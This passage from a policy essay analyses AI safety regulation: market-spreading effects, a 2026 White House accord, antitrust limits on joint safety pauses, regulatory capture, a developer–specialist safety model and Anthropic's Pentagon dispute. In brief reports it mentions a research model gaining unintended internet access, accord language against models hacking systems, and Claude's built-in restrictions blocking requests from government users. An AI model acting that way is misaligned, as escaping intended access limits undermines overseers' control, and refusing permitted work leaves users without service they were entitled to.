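Governments can also raise standards outside their own territory without a treaty. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). American law let California set stricter limits on car emissions than the rest of the country, and carmakers built cars that met those limits rather than abandon so large a market. Other states later gained the right to adopt California's limits, and in 1990 Congress moved the national limits towards them. Vogel found something similar in Europe, where German carmakers that already built cleaner cars for American buyers supported stricter European limits.

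Law professor Anu Bradford described a related process in *The Brussels Effect*, a 2012 article that became a book in 2020. Bradford argues that companies often follow European Union rules worldwide, even where governments haven't adopted them, because selling one version everywhere is cheaper than selling several. This requires a regulator able and willing to enforce strict rules, and the rules must apply to something that can't easily move elsewhere, such as consumers. The two conditions that matter most here are a market too large to leave and a product that is costly to make in two versions.

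The two-seller example can illustrate both conditions with numbers. Suppose one region requires the approval rule, and a seller's earnings there are proportional to the region's share of the world market. Adding the approval step to the product costs a seller a further 2, paid once. If the region has 40% of the market, a seller earns 45 × 0.40 = 18 there, so it will pay the 2 to stay. In a country with 3% of the market, it would earn only 1.35, so it would rather leave.

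If the seller drops the rule in the other 60% of the market, it gains 15 × 0.60 = 9. It will sell the careful version worldwide only if maintaining a second version costs more than that.

Making a second version of a car can require a different engine and exhaust system, more testing and separate stock. Even so, carmakers for years sold one version in California and a "49-state" version elsewhere. California's limits spread largely because other governments adopted them, and less because a single version for every state was cheaper.

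An AI agent is much easier to split by country. A seller usually knows which country a business customer is in, and can switch an approval step on there and off elsewhere. Companies already change their services by country. When Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in spring 2023, OpenAI blocked users in Italy and kept the service running in most other countries. A second setting would probably cost far less than 9, so an approval rule seems to fail Bradford's last condition.

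Rules on training and testing are more likely to spread. A developer trains a large model once, at great expense, and sells access to it in many countries. If one large market requires safety tests before release, the developer saves little by skipping them elsewhere, because it has already run them. The same goes for protecting the model from theft. The EU's AI Act contains duties of this kind for the most powerful models. A company can still release a model late in a strict market, or add a filter only there, but the underlying model has been tested either way.

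Multinational customers might extend the effect of an approval rule beyond the jurisdiction that adopts it. A bank that must use the approval step in Paris may also want it in its New York office, if only to train staff once. But a bank that wants to work faster might use the step only where it is required.

The political part of Vogel's account may carry over better. With the original numbers, both sellers earn 45 where everyone must follow the rule and 40 where nobody does, so sellers that already comply in one market have a reason to ask for the same law in another. Anthropic's June proposal fits this pattern in that it would have made some of California's existing duties national. The fit is only partial, because Anthropic was already publishing a framework before California required one.

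### The White House Accord

Two sellers stuck at 40 could also agree to keep the rule. On 29 September 2026, six companies made a roughly similar agreement, though about different safeguards, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signers as Trump and the heads or senior leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

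The text of the accord came largely from the industry. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the signing. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch where the other leaders agreed to the accord, but neither company signed.

The Accord is less than 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes in detail. The original had no timetable, but the companies and a White House task force agreed on dates in early December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

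| Layer | What the Accord asks for | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal controls** | Monitoring of what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; models should not hack or access systems in unintended ways | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| **Internal team** | Checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems found | Form the team by 31 December |
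| **External auditor or evaluator** | An independent assessment of whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December; no date for finishing the work |
| **Board committee** | Independent directors who receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January |

The line about hacking is the closest the Accord comes to a standard for deployed agents. None of the four layers settles whether an agent must ask before spending money or deleting data.

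The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", also has no penalty. The task force, named the Super Intelligence Force, has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In October it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A company might take this warning seriously, since an annoyed administration can cause it problems in other ways. One of the task force's leaders also chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can already act against companies that deceive consumers. That power might apply if a company advertised an audit that never took place, but it comes from existing consumer law, and the Accord adds nothing to it.

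There is little evidence of compliance so far. The earliest deadline is 31 December, so as of early December no company could have missed one. OpenAI's embedded assessors and Anthropic's evaluators fit the third layer, but Anthropic's promise of evaluators predates the Accord by more than two weeks. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to. A signer can therefore comply with part of the Accord without changing its existing practices or plans.

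The auditors' independence is another weak point. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord never defines who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope narrow enough to avoid the worst risks. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the objection is still good because two companies could honour the same promise with audits of very different quality.

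Good auditors could raise the chance of detecting a breach, but without a penalty, that would not by itself deter companies. Detection could still help if rivals learned of a breach quickly and responded with breaches of their own. Under the Accord, however, auditors report their findings to the company's own board, so rivals would learn of a breach only if someone passed the findings on.

Supporters can fairly answer that the Accord is meant as a beginning. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg called it a start that the whole industry could agree to, and that Amodei, who wants much more, also called it only "a start". The Accord's text acknowledges that it may one day make sense to turn the steps into law. If that happens, legislators will have working audit teams to copy. But a pledge can also reduce the pressure to legislate.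 Basu describes the Accord as Washington's response to a run of alarming safety failures, and Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility".

### Why rivals can't freely agree on a floor

The signers also promised to meet regularly to establish safety standards. The promise carried some risk, because eleven days earlier subscribers had sued several of the same companies for allegedly coordinating on safety.

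Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts treat nakedly anticompetitive deals, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, meaning regardless of any benefits. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms.

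A joint pause is risky under competition law because it looks like an agreement to restrict output, one of the classic offences. If several companies stop developing a type of model until they can make it safe, customers get fewer new models for a while. Each company also knows that its rivals won't use the time to overtake it, which is why the pause would hold but also why it looks like a cartel.

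Four people who pay for AI services made this argument in a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which they filed in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026 on behalf of a proposed nationwide class (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They allege that most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Amodei published the first essay and the leaders of the other companies publicly supported it.

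The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company slowing down by itself. According to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. To win, they will have to show an actual agreement, and executives praising a rival's essay on the same day may not count as one. Still, a careful seller that slows down alone, as the plaintiffs' position allows, earns 25 instead of 40 in the two-seller example.

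An agreement on an approval rule should be easier to defend than a pause. In the example, each seller earns 5 more when both keep the rule because they have fewer accidents, and prices needn't rise. But a court would also hear from customers who wanted the faster agent and could no longer buy it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous work. AI companies would do better to argue that the approval step makes the product more valuable than to argue that competition on speed is too dangerous to allow.

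Enforcing the agreement would make it harder to defend legally. There is little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to follow a published technical standard, but any seller can still gain 15 by ignoring it. The agreement may hold if the companies jointly punish a seller for offering a faster agent, but then it starts to resemble a boycott.

Legal uncertainty alone can deter companies from working together on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and Felstead suggests that they may have stuck to models already on sale because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would draw regulators' attention. In the September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate safety talks between companies or "at least enable" them with a narrow antitrust waiver. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

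Felstead sets out several ways to reduce the antitrust risk. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so an amendment would have to allow temporary, reviewable pauses tied to a specific danger. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats. Without Congress, companies can ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance, or the department and the FTC can issue new guidelines on cooperation between competitors to replace those they withdrew in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC and helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, voted against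 the withdrawal.

Of these, Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution and new guidelines a more immediate one. Guidelines also carry less risk than an exemption for "safety", which could shelter agreements that mainly protect the largest companies. But guidelines only indicate what the agencies will do. They don't bind courts, and they wouldn't have stopped four subscribers from suing. The remaining risk of a lawsuit is probably tolerable for companies that want to share information about incidents or write a common test. Companies that wanted to pause together, or to punish a rival for dropping an approval rule, would be unwise to rely on anything less than an act of Congress.

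## The case against minimum standards

An act of Congress could settle the antitrust question, but some people don't want Congress to set minimum standards for AI. Some suspect that the companies asking for rules would profit from them. Others worry that foreign rivals would ignore the rules and take business from the companies that follow them. A weak rule imposed on the wrong company can also backfire.

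### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that rules serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation to keep competitors out. David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, makes this charge against Amodei's November plan. He says the plan's requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and startups can't (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026).

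Suppose complying costs a developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 20% for one that takes in $100 million. Sacks adds that the plan doesn't work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. A supplier that adapts 100 of them could also pay $20 million if each assessment cost $200,000.

Amodei's principles apply to frontier models, so most custom models would be exempt as long as legislators define "frontier" narrowly. VandeHei and Allen answer Sacks differently, noting that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that users can download and customise until few safeguards remain. Supporters of rules can't fully rely on both answers, because exempting small models would exempt some of the ones that worry them. If regulators could measure a model's capabilities, a threshold based on those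 would address both concerns better than one based on the developer's revenue.

The leading companies do have a motive, since a law that drove out cheap competitors would be worth a lot to Anthropic or OpenAI. The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) that American companies are adopting Chinese models partly because they are cheap. But a law that raised only American developers' costs would make the Chinese models more attractive, so the leaders would gain from it only if the government also kept those models out. A safety law that also banned downloadable models would therefore deserve suspicion, particularly if nobody had tested whether the models were dangerous. Amodei's wish to deny Chinese developers advanced chips is closer to such a ban than the audits are, though it has an obvious security rationale.

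Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, told *The Guardian* before Britain's 2023 AI summit that long-term threats from AI deserved study but could distract politicians from immediate harms such as misinformation. Gomez was arguing about priorities and did not accuse anyone of regulatory capture. His argument is relevant to minimum standards because a smaller developer like Cohere would lose heavily from a broad law that made it prove its business software couldn't cause a catastrophe.

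People who want regulation are suspicious of the AI companies too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. This version of the charge supports rewriting the companies' drafts rather than doing without rules.

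A company can profit from a rule that also protects the public, so its motive for proposing a rule is weak evidence of whether the rule is a good one. The rule's terms are better evidence: who bears the cost, whether small developers are exempt, and whether the company accepts requirements it doesn't yet meet.

Amodei's plan does fairly well on the last point. Amodei calls Anthropic's measures so far "first steps towards voluntarily following this framework". The company is experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research into more capable ones, while the plan would require perhaps 60 to 90 days. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would more likely have proposed the 14 days it already observes.

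The plan also mostly spares small developers, but its effect on the leaders is harder to judge. A developer with the best models gives up the most by waiting to use them. On the other hand, limiting every company's rate of improvement could freeze the current ranking, with Anthropic near the top, though a limit that covered only models better than today's best would let others catch up.

Regulatory capture can also produce rules that are too weak. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Google's request that year for "federal pre-emption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". A mild federal law that cancels stricter state laws could be worth more to a large company than an expensive standard that hurts small rivals. Anthropic's June proposal looks better on this point, because the company opposed pre-emption unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own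 framework, and wanted states to keep their powers over matters such as child safety.

### Liability instead of a standard

Sacks wants to discipline AI companies through product liability instead of requiring them to get approval, Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He also thinks that the fear of AI "is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

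Liability spares regulators from deciding in advance which safeguards work, and a small developer that harms nobody pays no damages. But ordinary compensation may not be enough to make sellers keep their safeguards. In the example with two sellers, keeping the approval rule was profitable only when accidents cost the seller more than 25, two and a half times the damage they did.

The law may also not cover the relevant harm. European Union rules that apply from 9 December 2026 let people claim for damage from defective software without proving negligence. They cover destroyed data only if nobody used it for professional purposes, so a business that lost its customer database, as PocketOS did, would need to bring a different kind of claim.

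Without a standard, the government may still intervene, but less predictably. In June 2026 it required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone (Laufer, *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Fast Company Middle East). That month Constantin relayed a Politico report that AI executives who had backed deregulation now thought Trump's ad hoc crackdown was worse than anything President Biden had proposed (*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, 2026). A predictable minimum standard may be less burdensome, even for people who dislike regulation.

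### Rivals abroad

A few weeks after the order to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model and then published the weights for anyone to download. People who fear foreign competition expect more releases like this. They argue that safety rules cost money and cause delays, so a rival without such rules gets to market first, wins customers and spends the revenue on its next model. Investors and researchers may move to the rival too. Armies and intelligence agencies also use AI, so the country with the rules could lose security as well as sales.

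At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". Amodei does not oppose regulation, but he too insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

A rule's effect on a country's lead in such a race depends on what the rule slows. Suppose a country is six months ahead. If testing delays each release by two months, its lead in released products falls to four months and stays there. If a rule instead slows development by 10%, the country loses 1.2 months of its lead every year, and the lead is gone in five years. The objection is therefore much stronger against rules that slow development than against testing before release.

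Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, disputes the "Regulation Sacrifice", Abiri's term for the belief that each month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. For that belief to be true, a temporary gain in speed must produce a lasting lead, regulation must slow developers enough to matter, and the security gained by leading must outweigh the dangers of building AI with few safeguards.

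Abiri disputes that a lead in AI would last, citing a public ranking of chatbots based on users' votes. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China. Leads are hard to keep because costs fall fast, developers publish their models, and researchers take what they know to new jobs. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) likewise argues that U.S. export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading.

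Those figures are old for this field, and a chatbot ranking doesn't cover unreleased models. A short lead also weakens both sides' arguments. If China is only months behind, deregulation brings little lasting advantage, but a few months of delay could erase the lead. Abiri's reasoning is somewhat reassuring, since a country that fell behind could presumably catch up in the same way. It is less reassuring if AI takes over most AI research, because the leader might then pull away before anyone could copy its work.

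Abiri points out that China also regulates AI. Since 2023 it has required security assessments for generative AI services offered to the public, and Baidu's ERNIE Bot waited roughly six months for one. This weakens the claim that Chinese companies compete without regulation, but the wait is also an example of regulation slowing a company down. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork had become standard. China also dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules before adopting them, which suggests that its government worries about falling behind too.

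Abiri's other examples show that good administration makes regulation faster. The American drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. A British financial regulator let firms test products under supervision, and those firms raised 15% more funding. But faster reviews don't show that reviewed drugs reach patients sooner than unreviewed ones would, and the British scheme only made existing rules easier to satisfy. Abiri concedes that bad rules can do harm, and cites America's Dodd–Frank banking law, after which 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs, much the same problem that Sacks describes.

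The security argument is Abiri's strongest. If capabilities spread within months, a country that skips safeguards soon faces the same dangerous systems in other hands. Abiri expects cyberattacks and disinformation at first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. The disagreement is over whether the greater danger is a rival having better AI or anyone at all having dangerous AI. A rule that stops a model from helping to make a pathogen reduces the second danger and probably adds little to the first.

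Requiring agents to wait for a person's approval raises a smaller problem. A country that can enforce this rule can apply it to every seller in its market, including foreign ones, and domestic sellers can turn off the approval step in their exports. The competitive disadvantage falls mainly on domestic customers, whose agents must wait while foreign companies' agents don't. These customers still benefit overall if the approvals prevent more damage than the delays cause.

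### How a weak floor can backfire

Some floors could fail even with perfect enforcement and no foreign rivals. Laufer and colleagues model a developer, G, that builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, D, that adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. The product has a level of performance, α, and a level of safety, β. The companies act in order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer's model (θG), for the specialist's finished product (θD), or for both.
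2. The developer chooses its model's performance and safety, α₀ and β₀, and pays for them.
3. The specialist raises these to α₁ and β₁ and pays for the increase. It can't lower either.
4. The finished product earns revenue. The developer gets a share δ, and the specialist gets the rest, 1 − δ.

Either company may refuse to take part, in which case both earn nothing.

In the paper's main numerical example, the companies split the revenue equally, so δ is 0.5. Each unit of safety or performance brings in 1 of revenue. Each company's cost is the square of what it adds, which makes every further improvement dearer than the last. Performance doesn't change the cost of safety here, so the safety part of each company's earnings is:

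developer: 0.5β₁ − β₀²

specialist: 0.5β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

Without regulation, each company adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. Both stop at 0.25, so the product's total safety level is 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 0.4 for the finished product and sets no minimum for the developer. The product's safety is already 0.5, but the rule lowers it to 0.4, because the developer knows that the specialist must now reach 0.4 even without help. By doing no safety work, the developer saves 0.25² = 0.0625 and loses 0.05, its half of the revenue lost when safety falls. It gains 0.0125 overall, so it does no safety work, and the specialist does just enough to comply.

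The same cut would have been unprofitable before the rule existed. The specialist would have added only its usual 0.25, and the developer would have lost 0.125 in revenue to save 0.0625. The floor backfires because it guarantees that the specialist will make up for the developer's cut.

The table applies the paper's formulas to several floors. Earnings in every row include the 0.1875 that each company makes from performance.

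| Floor for developer (θG) | Floor for finished product (θD) | Safety added by developer | Safety added by specialist | Product's safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.50** | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | **0.40** | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| None | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | **0.60** | 0.488 | 0.128 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.25 | **0.75** | 0.313 | 0.500 |
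| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **1.00** | 0.438 | 0.438 |

In this example, a floor between 0.375 and 0.5 on the finished product alone lowers safety. A lower floor changes nothing, and a higher one raises safety at the specialist's expense. The developer earns more in both rows where the rule binds only the specialist. Large developers therefore have a reason to favour rules that apply only to the companies that build on their models, which is a more specific warning about regulatory capture than Sacks's.

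With the floors in the last row, the product is twice as safe as without regulation and both companies earn more. Laufer and colleagues find that these floors give the highest combined earnings in the example. The companies couldn't achieve this by promising each other to do more without a law to make the promise believable, because the specialist moves last and would do better by adding only 0.25. The developer would expect this and do less too.

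The effect doesn't depend on these particular numbers. For costs of this general form, Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the specialist (one at or below the level the product would have reached anyway) backfires whenever both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. In simulations, letting the companies bargain over how to split the revenue didn't remove the effect. In an example from the paper's first version, with one developer and three specialists, a floor of 1.2 on the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three products.

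But the result depends on treating safety as a single quantity that either company can supply. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that a company adapting a model can't easily find the weaknesses it inherits. If that company can't make up for safety work the developer skips, the developer may have no legal product to earn from, and so has less reason to skip it. If the regulator's test misses those weaknesses, however, a product could pass and be more dangerous than the result implies.

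The result also depends on θD applying to the finished product's total safety rather than to the specialist's contribution. If the law instead required the specialist to add at least 0.3 itself, the developer would still gain from contributing 0.25, because doing more would no longer reduce the specialist's duty. The product's total safety would then reach 0.55. An approval rule is closer to this kind of duty, since a company must build in the approval step however safe the underlying model is. A developer might still put slightly less effort into safety if it expected people to catch the model's mistakes.

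Laufer and colleagues also assume perfect enforcement and leave out competition between developers. Laufer describes the model as a study of how one company responds when a rule constrains another, not as a measure of any existing law. The model gives good reason to avoid weak minimum standards that bind only the last company in the chain, but little reason to avoid minimum standards altogether.

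### Different places, different standards

Even a well-placed standard may be wrong for some of the places that have to adopt it. The law professor Richard Revesz made this argument about American environmental law in *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992). Many people had defended national pollution standards as a way to stop states from undercutting one another to attract factories. Revesz replied that competition between states could work much like competition between companies. It may be sensible for one state to accept more pollution in exchange for jobs and wages, and for a richer state to choose cleaner air.

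A harmonised minimum standard for AI agents can also make some countries worse off. Suppose an approval rule costs 5 wherever it applies. In a country where agents handle hospital records, it prevents damage worth 10, for a net gain of 5. In another, where agents mostly book meetings, it prevents damage worth 3, for a net loss of 2. The second country would be worse off under the standard even if nobody there was in a competitive race. A poorer country might also value a cheap, fast agent more than a rich one does.

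Revesz also argued that even if states really were racing to attract factories, a national pollution standard would remove only one way of competing. States could still offer lower taxes or weaken other rules, and their residents may lose as much as before. Countries that agreed on a standard for AI could likewise keep competing for developers with subsidies or cheap electricity.

Revesz accepted that the argument doesn't cover pollution that crosses borders, because a state has little reason to count the harm it does to its neighbours. For the same reason, it doesn't cover the AI catastrophes that worry Amodei. The argument also assumes that governments weigh costs and benefits for their own residents reasonably well, and that many places compete, with none large enough to dictate terms. Only a few countries host leading AI developers, and each of those companies is big enough to bargain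 with a government. Revesz's case is therefore strongest for ordinary agents whose mistakes stay local, where a country could reasonably decide that its people don't need the approval step.

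## Does restraint cost AI companies market share?

The case for an approval rule depends partly on how much business a careful seller loses if it is the only one to keep such a rule. The loss of 20 in the two-seller example was an invented number, but several AI companies held back in 2026, and what happened to them gives some idea of the real losses. The clearest case is Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, in which Anthropic kept a limit on autonomy that the department, a large customer, wanted removed.

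### The uses Anthropic refused

In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. By January 2026 Anthropic allowed military users to do things its commercial terms prohibited, including offensive cyber operations. It did not allow them to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

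In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, Judge Rita Lin writes in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance and that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. It didn't permanently rule out autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei wrote that the company had offered to help make them more reliable, but that the department hadn't accepted.

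The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude. This made the limits weaker than an approval step that blocks a command, but the department still wouldn't accept them.

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said the department had many other vendors and none had raised these concerns. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the department would label the company a "supply chain risk". Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* recounts.

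The department thus had a replacement within a day, but it is less clear how far the standard fell. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics say its agreement allows broad military use, including surveillance of US citizens. Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a note to staff, then apologised for the note in an Anthropic statement after it leaked.

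No seller could have won the department's business with stricter terms, because in January Hegseth had ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Congress could impose limits that a seller couldn't, because the clause would not cover a use that Congress had prohibited, whichever company supplied the model. Some members of Congress have called for rules on the department's use of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service.

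### The contract and the punishment

Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic little by itself. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. That is about 0.5% of the company's annualised revenue in early March, which BingX's *Anthropic annual revenue races past $19 billion* (2026) puts at over $19 billion. The department's share of revenue would be somewhat higher, because it also got Claude through other contractors.

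The label threatened far greater losses. Congress created the power to apply it for cases where an adversary might sabotage a military system. Hegseth also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The label almost certainly resulted from Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses, which an appeals court called the "impetus" in an order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

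Estimates of the damage vary widely. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Fortune (2026) in early March that businesses were putting "pencils down" on Claude projects. Unnamed insiders in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) expected Anthropic to lose tens of billions of dollars in contracts in coming years if the label remained. Anthropic says it has already lost billions, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

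None of these figures comes from published accounts, and Anthropic had reason to stress the harm in court and play it down elsewhere. Booth reports that the company told its commercial customers they were "unaffected". That assurance and the claim of harm could both be true, because the label may have placed no legal duty on most customers, but some may still have left to avoid trouble with the government.

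Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August, finding that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. In Washington, a federal appeals court declined in April to suspend the label under the other law. That left Anthropic shut out of defence contracts but able to work with other agencies, MeriTalk reported.

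The appeals court upheld the label on 25 September by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority held that the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

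The appeals judges also worried that safeguards could act at the wrong moment, noting that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin discussed one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. A military buyer could raise the same objection to an approval step, because it could stop an agent when the buyer needs the agent most.

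The law may protect a careful company from retaliation without requiring anyone to buy from it. The courts disagreed about the punishment, but even a complete victory wouldn't restore the company's contract. When Lin (2026) blocked the government's measures in March, the order left the department free to move to other AI providers.

Anthropic also had an unusually strong position. Insiders cited by Axios thought rivals might need months to match Claude's usefulness in warfare. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, a senior official was still sending it contract language and wrote "we are very close here". In April, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to news reports cited by Lin. A company with an ordinary product would probably have been less likely to keep such customers.

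Some of the public responded warmly, and on 28 February Claude overtook ChatGPT to top Apple's chart of free US apps. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which fits Amodei's claim that staff care about a company's conduct. But the app is free to download, and signing a brief is much easier than changing jobs.

### Delays and pauses

A company that delays a model gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead, even though it turns no customer away. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). This delay was on top of Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

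In early December the announcement was less than a week old, too recent for any effect to show in customer numbers or revenue. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. One likely reason for the small figure is that smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. If the estimate is right, the delay itself adds very little time, and its value depends on what Anthropic does with the six weeks. The commercial delay could be longer, because customers might still get the next model six weeks late.

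The pause on releases could drive away more customers than the training delay. Few customers notice when a training run starts, but a customer who wants a better model now may buy one from a competitor.

OpenAI had already paused training twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI described the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Both pauses concerned training, so they didn't take existing products off the market.

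These pauses are a poor measure of how much a company loses by choosing to be cautious. The second followed a failure that OpenAI had to fix, and continuing could have hurt the company more if it had led to another breach. Still, the two companies slowed down within a few months of each other, so each loses less ground to the other. OpenAI's pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and Anthropic's delay will last at least 42. If OpenAI fell behind by 25 days and Anthropic by 42, Anthropic would lose only 17 days to OpenAI. The true gap is probably larger, because OpenAI's August pause covered only some of its training.

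### What customers pay for

Anthropic, the company best known for restraint, was doing well commercially. Menlo Ventures estimated in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (December 2025) that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models, compared with 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. Two years earlier, OpenAI had 50% and Anthropic 12%. The figures are a year old and come from an investor in Anthropic, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a reputation for caution drives business customers away.

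They don't show that caution attracted those customers either. Booth names the coding agent Claude Code as one of Anthropic's fastest-growing products, and developers may have chosen it because it wrote better code. Strong sales could also have made caution easier, since a company with a popular product can afford to refuse a contract worth 0.5% of its revenue. Few businesses want to run autonomous weapons or watch the whole population, so most of Anthropic's customers gave up nothing when it refused to allow these uses.

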